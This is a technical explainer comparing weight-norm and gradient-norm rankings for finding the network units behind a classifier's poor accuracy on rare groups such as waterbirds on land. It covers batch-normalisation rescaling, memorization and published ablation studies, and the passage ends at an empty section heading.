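# Weight norm versus gradient norm for finding the units behind a model's behaviour on a subset of data

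## The question and the vocabulary it needs

A neural network that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds can do well on average and badly on one kind of picture. In *The Silent Majority*, a set of slides on their own experiments, You, Dai and colleagues report that their network was right on 99.79% of landbirds shown on land but only 38.35% of waterbirds shown on land. Most waterbirds in the training set had water behind them, so the background predicted the label nearly as well as the bird did. For a mallard in a forest, though, the background suggests the wrong label.

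Which parts of the network are responsible for its answers on those mallards? ResNet-50, the 50-layer image classifier used repeatedly in these experiments, has about 26,500 channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Switching the channels off one at a time and re-running the pictures would take about 26,500 rounds of testing for a single network, and would still miss channels that matter only in combination. A ranking that takes little compute and puts the responsible channels near the top would save most of that work. Two common ways to rank channels are the weight norm and the gradient norm. The weight norm is the Euclidean length of a channel's weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and uses no data. The gradient norm measures how steeply the network's error on a chosen group of pictures changes as the channel's weights change.

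*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses both rankings on a bird classifier and concludes that a very small set of channels stores what the network has learned about the rare pictures. The results could also mean that the network classifies rare pictures by such small margins that disturbing almost any influential channel changes some of its answers.

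### Units

A unit is whatever the ranking ranks. In a convolutional network it is a channel. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across its input and produces one output map per channel. The documentation for PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the convolution layer in a widely used programming library, gives the weights as a four-dimensional array, in the ordinary case of shape (output channels, input channels, kernel height, kernel width). It gives the output of channel *j* as

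output(*j*) = bias(*j*) + Σₖ weight(*j*, *k*) ⋆ input(*k*)

where ⋆ means sliding one grid over one input map and taking a weighted sum at each position. All the weights of channel *j* therefore sit in one slice of the array. A layer of shape 256 × 256 × 3 × 3, the example that You and colleagues use, has 256 units with 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 weights each.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, computes mostly by multiplying vectors by matrices. PyTorch stores such a matrix with shape (output features, input features). Each row produces one output number and counts as one unit, or neuron. A matrix of shape 768 × 2,304 therefore has 768 neurons with 2,304 weights each. Usage varies between papers. You et al., for example, use "neuron" for the channels of ResNet-50 as well as for the neurons of ViT-Small, a small vision transformer.

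### Loss, gradient and ablation

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is near zero when the network is confident in the correct label and large when it is confident in a wrong one. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples.

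The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that give how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. During training, the algorithm repeatedly estimates the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed on any chosen set of examples. For instance, one can freeze the trained network, feed it only the waterbirds on land, and compute the slopes for the 2,304 weights of one channel. The Euclidean length of this list of slopes is the channel's gradient norm for that group.

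Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, also contain batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each channel, it subtracts the mean of the channel's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, both computed over all pictures in the batch and all positions in each picture. It then applies a learned scale and shift to each channel. After training, the mean and variance are fixed, so the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition. Ioffe and Szegedy note that BN(*W*u) = BN((*aW*)u), so multiplying all of a layer's weights *W* by a factor *a* does not change the normalised output. The size of those weights alone is therefore a doubtful measure of their effect.

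Ablation means removing a unit and measuring what changes. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2019). Units in an artificial network are easy to ablate. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues set a unit's weights and bias to zero and ran the network on the held-out images again.

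When batch normalisation follows a convolution, zeroing the convolution's weights alone leaves the channel producing the same output for every picture. That output need not be zero, because the normalisation still subtracts its fixed mean and adds its shift. Removing a unit can also raise accuracy on part of the data, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. When Meyes and colleagues removed one unit from a small classifier of handwritten digits, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, while accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points.

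### Two datasets with a rare group

A spurious correlation is one between the label and a feature that often occurs with it in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to contain one. They cut out each bird from an existing collection of photographs and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

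CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, contains a correlation between hair colour and gender that nobody planted. Sagawa and colleagues set the task of predicting whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is the person's gender as the dataset records it. The accuracies below come from the slides by You and colleagues.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy |
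|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | 99.79% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% | 77.68% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | 38.35% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | 92.48% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44% | 97.78% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41% | 99.86% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14% | 85.88% |
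| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 1% | 36.99% |

Pictures that follow the correlation form the majority groups, and pictures that break it form the minority groups. Waterbirds has two majority groups and two minority groups. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men. About 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so "not blond" is almost always the right guess for a man and is still the better guess for a woman.

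The small size of the rare groups limits how precisely anyone can measure accuracy on Waterbirds. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so one picture accounts for 1.8 percentage points of that group's training accuracy, and a change of three or four points amounts to two pictures. For blond men in CelebA, one picture accounts for 0.07 points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets so that the rare groups would be large enough to give steadier estimates. The labels have also needed correction, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version of Waterbirds. The same paper reports that most of the competing methods it tested lost a notable amount of accuracy when the mix of species in the minority group changed, so the pictures within "waterbirds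 on land" also differ in ways that affect accuracy.

Group accuracy is the share of a group's pictures that the network classifies correctly, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures. With standard training, the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The average can be this high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, so a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only about 1.2 points.

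Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on training details, even when the method is nominally the same. Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% on Waterbirds when they stopped standard training early, while *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.6% for standard training with the stopping point chosen using group labels. The worst group can also change. It is waterbirds on land in the table above, but in the ResNet-50 that You and colleagues used for their ablations it is landbirds on water, with 35.68% test accuracy against 56.98% for waterbirds on land. A list of responsible units therefore describes one trained network and may not carry over to another.

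### Memorization

In that first run by Sagawa and colleagues, the network classified all of the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and then managed only 60.0% on new pictures from its worst group. Memorization is the usual name for this: getting an atypical training example right without getting similar unseen examples right. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers an informal test. A learning algorithm has memorized an example's label if the network predicts that label after training on the full dataset, but would be unlikely to predict it after training on the same data without the example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this as a score:

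mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − P(correct on *i* after training without *i*)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A score near 1 means the rest of the data did not help the model with this example.

Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the networks trained on a given picture with those that were not. About 32% of the training pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing those pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. This fits Feldman's argument that a network has to memorize rare cases when the data contain too few others like them.

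Memorization does more harm when a spurious correlation is present, and Bayat and colleagues show why with a toy problem. Each input has a strong feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time and a weaker feature that predicts the label reliably. If the input contains only these two features, the network learns the strong one first, then has to shift to the reliable one to fit the exceptions. If each input also carries its own random noise, the network can recognise every exception by its noise. The training loss then goes to zero, and nothing pushes the network toward the reliable feature. On Waterbirds, they estimated a memorization score for each training picture and found higher scores in the minority groups.

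You and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a whole group whose training accuracy does not carry over to the test set. Their network only partly fits even this looser definition. Accuracy falls by about 12 percentage points between training and test for both minority groups, and by less than 1.5 for the majority groups. But the network classified only 47.83% of the landbirds on water correctly in training, and it is unlikely to have memorized the labels of pictures it still gets wrong.

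### Three senses of "important"

Writers on this subject call a unit important in three different senses, and the difference decides what an ablation can prove.

In the plainest sense, a unit is important if removing it lowers the model's overall accuracy. The digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues had 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4.

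A unit may instead matter to one group, whatever it does elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of scene and found a channel in it that responds to beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such a channel could go unnoticed in Waterbirds too, since misclassifying every waterbird on land barely changes the average accuracy.

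The claim that a unit matters to one group *and not to the others* is stronger, and only a comparison across groups can support it. Removing unit 12 from the digit classifier lowered accuracy on the digit 1 by more than 80 points, but the unit was equally vital to 4, 7 and 9. Unit 19 comes closer, because removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and damaged the digit 1 much more than any other digit. The stronger claim is the kind You and colleagues make when they write that a few units hold the network's memory of minority examples and hardly affect the majority.

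Neither ranking measures that directly. The weight norm is computed without any pictures, so it gives the same list for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, and it can find the units behind a rare group only if those units happen to have large weights. The gradient norm does change with the group, but a unit that ranks near the top for waterbirds on land may rank just as high for every other group, and checking this requires computing those rankings too.

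## Ranking units by the size of their weights

Ranking by weight norm needs nothing except the trained network:

1. Compute the weight norm of each unit.
2. Sort the units by this number, largest first, either across the whole network or separately within each layer.
3. Take the first *k* units on the list, or the first *k* in each layer.

Ranking units by the size of their weights is fast because the network never has to run. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, scored all 12 million weights of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, by size in 3.2 milliseconds. A score based on the sensitivity of the loss to each weight took 51 to 155 milliseconds, depending on how many pictures were used.

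You and colleagues sort units both across the whole network, which they call "unstructured tracing", and layer by layer, which they call "structured tracing". These labels can mislead, since "unstructured" usually means working with single weights instead of whole units. In their main network-wide experiments, they remove only the top one, two or three of about 26,500 channels, so their conclusions depend on the few highest-ranked channels.

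### Why people trust large weights

Ranking units by the size of their weights comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Researchers were using weight size to decide what to delete in the late 1980s, and many still do. The reasoning resembles that of linear regression, where a predictor with a small coefficient contributes little and can be removed. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, point out that this works in regression only when all the predictors are on the same scale. Measuring a person's height in millimetres instead of metres makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller, but height is just as informative. They argue that deep networks often don't meet this condition.

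The rule is not fully reliable even for pruning. *C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025) notes that deleting small weights in one pass can remove critical ones when the pruning is heavy.

Even if small weights are dispensable, it doesn't follow that large weights are decisive. A successful pruning run is weak evidence for the ranking it used. Pruning the bottom half of a ranking doesn't test the order of the top half, because all of it stays in the network. Retraining after pruning also makes up for many mistakes in choosing which weights to remove. Gonon and colleagues pruned between 10% and 80% of ResNet-18's weights, once by size and once by a different score, and the two versions had the same test accuracy after retraining.

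A unit with large weights can also matter little for ordinary reasons. Two channels with large weights may respond to the same pattern, so that removing either one has little effect. A later layer may multiply a channel's output by weights near zero. A unit may also have a strong but harmful effect. Bauvin and colleagues sort units into critical, neutral and detrimental, where removing a detrimental unit makes the correct answer more probable on average.

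### One list for every group

You and colleagues call their weight-norm criterion "group invariant" because it gives all four Waterbirds groups the same list. Their gradient ranking gives each group a separate list, so they may be removing different channels when they test waterbirds on land and landbirds on land. The advantage of the weight norm in an experiment is that they remove the same channels every time, so any difference between groups comes from how the groups respond to that removal.

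That contrast still cannot show that the units picked by ranking are specific to the rare group. If the rare pictures have small margins, removing other influential channels would produce the same contrast, so one would also have to remove channels from elsewhere in the list for comparison.

### Rescaling changes the norm but not the function

A more basic problem follows from the invariance that Ioffe and Szegedy noted: under batch normalisation, the length of a filter is arbitrary. Suppose a channel has weights *w* and batch normalisation follows the convolution. For an input patch *x*, the channel's output is

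*y* = γ (*w*·*x* − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *w*·*x* over the current batch, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. Now multiply *w* by a positive number *a*. The quantities *w*·*x*, μ and σ all grow by the factor *a*, the factor cancels, and *y* stays the same. The loss *L* therefore satisfies

*L*(*aw*) = *L*(*w*) for every *a* > 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to *w* gives *a*∇*L*(*aw*) = ∇*L*(*w*), or

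∇*L*(*aw*) = ∇*L*(*w*) / *a*.

So the weight norm grows by the factor *a*, the gradient norm shrinks by the same factor, and the network still computes the same function. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) contains this result, and *Norm matters* (2018) notes that it holds separately for each channel of a convolutional layer.

Differentiating with respect to *a* instead, and then setting *a* = 1, gives

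*w*·∇*L*(*w*) = 0.

Making the filter longer, by multiplying its weights by some *a* > 1, does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018) prove both statements in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*. The weight-times-gradient score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss changes if one sets a unit's weights to zero. Because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, the score summed over a whole filter is zero for every batch-normalized channel, however much removing the channel would increase the loss. The estimate fails because the invariance holds for every positive *a* but not for *a* = 0, where the channel's output becomes a constant.

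Two details limit the derivation. Practical versions of batch normalisation add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which breaks the exact invariance, though Arora and colleagues consider the effect negligible except in extreme cases. More importantly here, μ and σ are stored numbers after training, so multiplying *w* alone by *a* changes the output. Multiplying the stored μ and σ by *a* as well gives an equivalent network. The weight norm and the gradient norm then change just as before, but the gradient is generally no longer at right angles to the weights. Anyone who reports gradient norms for a group of pictures should therefore say whether the network was using batch statistics or stored ones.

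This small example shows how rescaling can affect a ranking. Filters A and B each have two weights and are followed by batch normalisation. The last two columns of the table contain the gradient norm and the product of the weight and gradient norms.

| Filter | Weights | Weight norm | Gradient | Gradient norm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.08, −0.06) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
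| A, divided by 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At first, A leads by weight norm and B leads by gradient norm. After someone divides A's weights by 5, both rankings are reversed, but the network still gives the same output as before for each picture.

Rescaling does not change the product of the two norms. If one filter ranks above another on both lists, its product is larger too, so no rescaling can put it below the other on both. Ranking near the top of both lists is therefore somewhat better evidence that a filter is behind the behaviour than ranking near the top of only one.

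### The same freedom without batch normalisation

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. As *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) explains, one can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function.

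Many language models have a related freedom in their gated feed-forward layers. Such a layer passes its input *x* through two matrices, the gate and the up-projection, multiplies the two results together neuron by neuron, and uses a third matrix, the down-projection, to return to the original size:

output = Σⱼ *d*ⱼ φ(*g*ⱼ·*x*) (*u*ⱼ·*x*)

Here *g*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ are row *j* of the gate and of the up-projection, *d*ⱼ is column *j* of the down-projection, and φ is a fixed activation function. Multiplying *u*ⱼ by *a* and dividing *d*ⱼ by *a* leaves the output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states this for all neurons of the layer at once. The rescaling multiplies the norm of *u*ⱼ by *a* and divides its gradient norm by *a*, and it does the reverse to *d*ⱼ. The gate row usually cannot be rescaled this way, because φ does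 not scale in proportion to its input, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains. A list that mixes gate rows with up-projection rows therefore compares norms that the layer's function partly determines with norms that can change without affecting that function.

Attention layers, in which a transformer combines information from different positions, allow similar rescaling. Each attention head compares positions by multiplying "queries" with "keys", so scaling down its key weights can offset scaling up its query weights. This is relevant to vision transformers like the ViT-Small of You and colleagues.

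Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that such rescaling can produce any gradient ranking. The proof adds the squared gradient norms of two matrices that can be rescaled against each other. If the squared norms start at *p* and *q*, their total after rescaling by *c* is *pc*² + *q*/*c*². This total has a minimum but no maximum, so rescaling can raise each unit's score as high as one likes, and choosing *c* separately for each unit can put the units in any order.

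In practice the effect is smaller but still visible. When Kim rescaled the feed-forward neurons of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, a median of 35% of the neurons with the largest gradients remained in that group. Kim also pruned the 22 attention heads with the smallest gradients in each of two equivalent versions of a text classifier. The two sets of pruned heads differed in four heads, and accuracy after pruning was 50.92% in one version and 94.84% in the other. Gonon and colleagues found the same kind of instability for weight size. When they randomly rescaled a trained ResNet-18 without changing its function, pruning by size selected different weights and test accuracy dropped sharply.

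Researchers don't rescale networks at random before ranking their units. Kim notes that some compression tools do rescale weights, but the networks in this literature mostly come straight from training. Kim also measured how unbalanced the paired attention matrices are in eight public models, and found that factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would balance them, which is much milder than most of the rescalings in the experiments. Weight norms in ordinary networks may therefore still be meaningful, but the theorem shows that they are not a property of the function, so any meaning they have must come from the way training sets them.

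### What sets the length of a filter

A filter's norm depends partly on how many weights it has. If two filters have weights of the same typical size but one has four times as many, its norm is twice as large. ResNet-50 has some filters with 64 weights and others with 4,608, so their norms would differ by a factor of about 8.5 if their weights were the same typical size.

Training can produce this bias by itself. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, study weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gradient steps tend to lengthen a filter and weight decay shortens it, and eventually the two balance. For AdamW, the usual training algorithm for transformers, they derive the length at which this happens:

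‖*w*‖ ≈ √(η*C* / 2λ)

where η is the learning rate (the step size), λ is the strength of the weight decay and *C* is the number of weights in the filter. Nothing in this formula depends on what the filter detects. If it held exactly, a network-wide ranking would sort filters by size, and a ranking within one layer would consist of ties and noise. The derivation assumes that normalisation makes the filter's length irrelevant and that random variation between batches dominates the gradients, so real filters will deviate from it, but Kosson and colleagues found that the predictions held well in a variety of networks.

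With the older algorithm, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a filter's length instead depends on the size of the gradients it receives during training, according to Kosson and colleagues. Combining their formula with the rescaling rule above shows that, at equilibrium, the squared weight norm is proportional to the average squared gradient norm, with the same constant for all filters that share a learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Long filters are then the ones with large gradients, whatever they detect, so some agreement between the two rankings may come from the training algorithm. However, these gradients come from ordinary training batches, and a gradient computed on 56 waterbirds after training could be quite different.

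Neither formula applies directly to the bird classifier of You and colleagues, who set weight decay to zero, so nothing balances the growth of the weights. Arora and colleagues show that a plain gradient step is at a right angle to the weights of such a filter and therefore always makes it longer, so its length accumulates throughout training. You and colleagues used Adam, whose steps need not be at a right angle to the weights. But they also started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so a channel may be near the top of their list because of that earlier training rather than its training on Waterbirds.

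Ranking within each layer removes the bias from filter size, since all filters in a layer have the same number of weights. The rescaling problem remains, because each filter can have its own factor *a*. Ranking within layers also requires choosing how many units to take from each one, and Ye and colleagues stress that layers do not contribute equally.

There are better data-free scores. Ye and colleagues rank channels by the batch normalisation scale γ, which multiplies an output that already has a standard size. The arbitrary length of the filter therefore doesn't affect the score, although one can still scale γ and the shift β up and the next layer's weights down without changing the network's output. Gonon and colleagues score a weight by multiplying the absolute weights along each path through the network that contains it, then adding up the products. Their score does not change under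 any of the rescalings they consider. But neither method uses any pictures, so each gives the same ranking for every group.

### A direct test of large weights

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on three convolutional networks: LeNet-5, a small early design, and the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures in 10 classes) and Mini-ImageNet (60,000 pictures in 100 classes). The "weight-level neurons" they ranked are single weights, not units. They sorted all the weights by absolute value, cut the list into ten equal intervals and ran three experiments.

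Chen and colleagues set weights to zero one at a time, ranked them by the effect on test accuracy, and compared this ranking with the ranking by size. The overlap was highest in the top 10% on CIFAR-10, at slightly more than 25%. When they narrowed the comparison to the top 1–2%, the overlap did not change significantly on CIFAR-10, but the association was stronger on Mini-ImageNet. In an appendix, they report a 42% overlap for a LeNet trained on price charts of futures contracts, so the "25% at most" in their abstract applies only to the two photograph datasets.

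How low is 25%? The answer depends on what the number measures, and here the paper has a problem. The following check is not in the paper. For interval *m*, the printed formula is

*R*(*m*) = [overlap of the top *m* intervals − overlap of the top *m* − 1 intervals] / [weights per interval]

When this is added up over all ten intervals, the subtractions cancel in sequence and leave the overlap of the two complete lists, which contain the same weights. The sum is therefore 10, and the average of *R* must be 1, or 100%, however much the rankings disagree. *R* can also exceed 1 for a single interval, although Chen and colleagues state that it cannot. For example, if two rankings of two weights are opposite and each interval holds one weight, *R* is 0 for the first interval and 2 for the second.

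The reported curves average far below 100%, with the ten values for the price charts averaging 12.9%. Most likely the curves show the share of weights in each interval of one list that fall in the same interval of the other, in which case unrelated rankings would score about 10%. The two definitions are equivalent for the top interval, so the 25% there holds under either one, and it is about two and a half times the chance level. Large weights are more likely than others to affect accuracy, but most of them are not among the weights that affect it most.

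Even this figure is hard to interpret for the larger networks. The test sets contain about 6,000 pictures, so accuracy can take only about 6,000 different values. ResNet-18 has more than 11 million weights, so most of them must be tied in the ranking by accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network has an effect close to noise, and they consider the overlap results most reliable for LeNet. Such noise pushes the overlap towards chance, so the true association could be stronger than the measured 25%.

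**Disturbance.** In the second experiment, they changed all the weights in one interval at once, by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, or by multiplying or dividing. For comparison, they applied the same change to a random 10% of all weights. The table shows the drop in accuracy for two of the four operations.

| Network and dataset | Operation | Top 10% | Next 10% | Bottom 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
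| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Add | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | Add | 32.86 | 17.60 | 1.07 | 10.66 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | Divide | 72.36 | 6.38 | 1.99 | 2.52 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Add | 33.75 | 18.86 | 2.71 | 7.55 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Divide | 71.94 | 4.95 | 2.34 | 3.93 |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | Add | 36.21 | 11.66 | 8.91 | 4.25 |
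| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | Divide | 55.60 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.52 |

The paper gives these drops in percentage points, but they are probably percentages of the original accuracy. The accuracy scale for ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet ends at about 40%, so accuracy cannot fall by 72 points.

As Chen and colleagues point out, multiplying or dividing changes large weights by a larger amount, so it is bound to make them look important. Adding and subtracting are fairer, and changing the top 10% in these ways still did about 3 to 9 times as much damage as changing a random 10%. This is the best evidence in the paper that large weights matter collectively, but Chen and colleagues chose the size of each change by its effect on the top interval, and that choice weakens the evidence. There was also an exception to the pattern when they subtracted a fixed amount in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet. Three intervals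 in the lower half of the list each lost 21.37, more than the 15.69 for the top interval. Three identical values in a row look like an error or a floor of some kind, and the paper does not explain them.

**Retraining.** Finally, Chen and colleagues set one interval of weights to zero, held it there and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks recovered, sometimes performing better than before, unless the interval removed was the top 10%. The abstract gives the remaining loss in that case as 10–20%, but the results section reports that both ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. LeNet also lost accuracy but stayed above guessing. When they divided the top 10% more finely, they traced the permanent damage in the ResNets to a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Removing the other large weights allowed almost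 full recovery.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these extreme weights sit at critical points in the network, and they also mention a general loss of capacity as a possible cause. Another possible cause, which they do not discuss, is that the ranking included the batch normalisation scales. Both ResNets have one such scale, γ, per channel. These scales usually start at 1, while a typical convolution weight in such networks is a few hundredths, so the scales would rank at the very top if included. ResNet-50 has about 26,500 of them among roughly 25 million parameters, or about 0.1%. Fixing them at zero would make each channel's output constant, and retraining the other weights could not restore the lost information about the image. This explanation would be consistent with LeNet not collapsing, since the standard LeNet-5 has no batch normalisation.

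This is a conjecture. The paper defines the ranked weights as the weights of filters, which would exclude the scales γ, and it explicitly leaves out biases because their sizes "follow a different scale". But it does not say how it treated γ, which many programs store under the name "weight". Repeating the experiment with γ excluded from the ranking would settle the question.

The results apply only loosely to whole units. A filter with 2,304 weights of 0.05 each has a norm of 2.4, while a filter with a single weight of 1 and the rest near zero has a norm of about 1. The second filter ranks lower as a unit even though it contains the largest single weight. Chen and colleagues list this difference among their study's limitations, along with the lack of error estimates and the modest accuracy of their networks. They also measured only overall accuracy, so their experiments cannot show whether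 large weights matter more for rare pictures than for common ones.

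## Ranking units by the size of the gradient on a chosen group

You and colleagues compute their gradient ranking as follows for a group *j* of training pictures:

1. Freeze the trained network and compute its cross-entropy loss on the pictures in group *j*.
2. For each unit, compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the unit's weights.
3. Sort the units by the Euclidean length of this gradient, largest first.
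4. Take the first *k* units, either from the whole network or from one layer.

Ranking units this way takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the weights at once. For waterbirds on land, it takes a single pass over 56 pictures.

The gradient of the group's loss is the average of the gradients for the individual pictures, and the ranking uses the length of that average. If raising a weight lowers the loss on one waterbird picture and raises it on another by the same amount, the two gradients cancel for that weight. A unit with strong effects on both pictures can therefore rank near the bottom.

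### The version without group labels

Group labels are often unavailable, so You and colleagues also have a version that uses high-loss training pictures in place of the group. In each epoch of fine-tuning, they compute the loss of every training picture, draw 128 at random from the 256 with the highest loss, and compute the gradient on that batch.

The accuracies that You and colleagues report for the network in their removal experiments give a rough estimate of how many of the 256 pictures belong to the rare groups.

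| Group | Training pictures | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 93 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 96 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 17 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 25 |

With two classes, every misclassified picture has a higher loss than every correctly classified one, because the model gives its correct label a probability below one half. The 256 hardest pictures would therefore include all 231 misclassified ones and 25 others. Between 113 and 138 of the 256 (44% to 54%) would come from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the training set. So the method finds rare pictures quite well, but about half of its selection would be majority pictures that are hard for some other reason. Other label-free methods use different signals. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), for example, uses sensitivity to perturbation.

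It is unclear which version You and colleagues used in their removal experiments. The main text defines a separate gradient for each group, but the methods section describes the 256 hardest pictures as the source for "gradient-based neuron modification". If the methods section is right, all four groups shared one list, as they do with the weight norm. In the fine-tuning experiments, restricting the hard pictures to the minority groups didn't help. Worst-group accuracy was 74.45% with the restriction and 76.64% without it, a small difference given that results varied by about 5 points between runs.

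### A small change is different from removal

If a unit's weights move by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about *g*·δ, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. Among all movements of length ε, the one along the gradient raises the loss most, by about ε‖*g*‖. The gradient norm is therefore the maximum rate at which moving the unit's weights can raise the loss. For example, with a gradient norm of 0.2, moving the weights by 0.001 can raise the loss by at most about 0.0002.

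Removal is a different movement. It takes the weights from *w* to zero, so it has a fixed direction and a length of ‖*w*‖, which is rarely small. A Taylor expansion gives an estimate of its effect:

*L*(*w* + δ) = *L*(*w*) + *g*·δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + …

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. Setting δ = −*w* and dropping everything after the first-order term gives

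*L*(0) − *L*(*w*) ≈ −*w*·*g*.

*Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) derives the weight-times-gradient score for single weights. The sign of a unit's score predicts whether removing the unit will raise the loss (positive) or lower it (negative), which matters when the aim is to find the units that help a rare group.

The score also equals −‖*w*‖ ‖*g*‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the weights and the gradient. The gradient norm alone omits the weight norm and cos φ. Multiplying it by the weight norm gives an upper bound on the size of the first-order effect. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a bound of this kind, plus a curvature term, to limit how much a group's loss can rise after pruning. The bound can be very loose for a single channel. If the weights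 and gradient pointed in random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, their cosine would typically be about 1/48, and the first-order effect would be about 2% of the bound.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, tested several scores against the measured effect of removing filters. In three networks trained on ImageNet, they set filters to zero one at a time, ranked them by the squared change in loss, and compared this ranking with the one each score gave. In the table, 1 means the rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

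| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-times-gradient, measured after batch normalisation | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Weight-times-gradient, squared for each weight and then summed | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| Weight norm | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

The first-order estimate can therefore be very good, and it clearly beats the weight norm. But the comparison doesn't include the gradient norm alone, and it uses ordinary ImageNet images instead of a rare group.

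### When the first-order estimate fails

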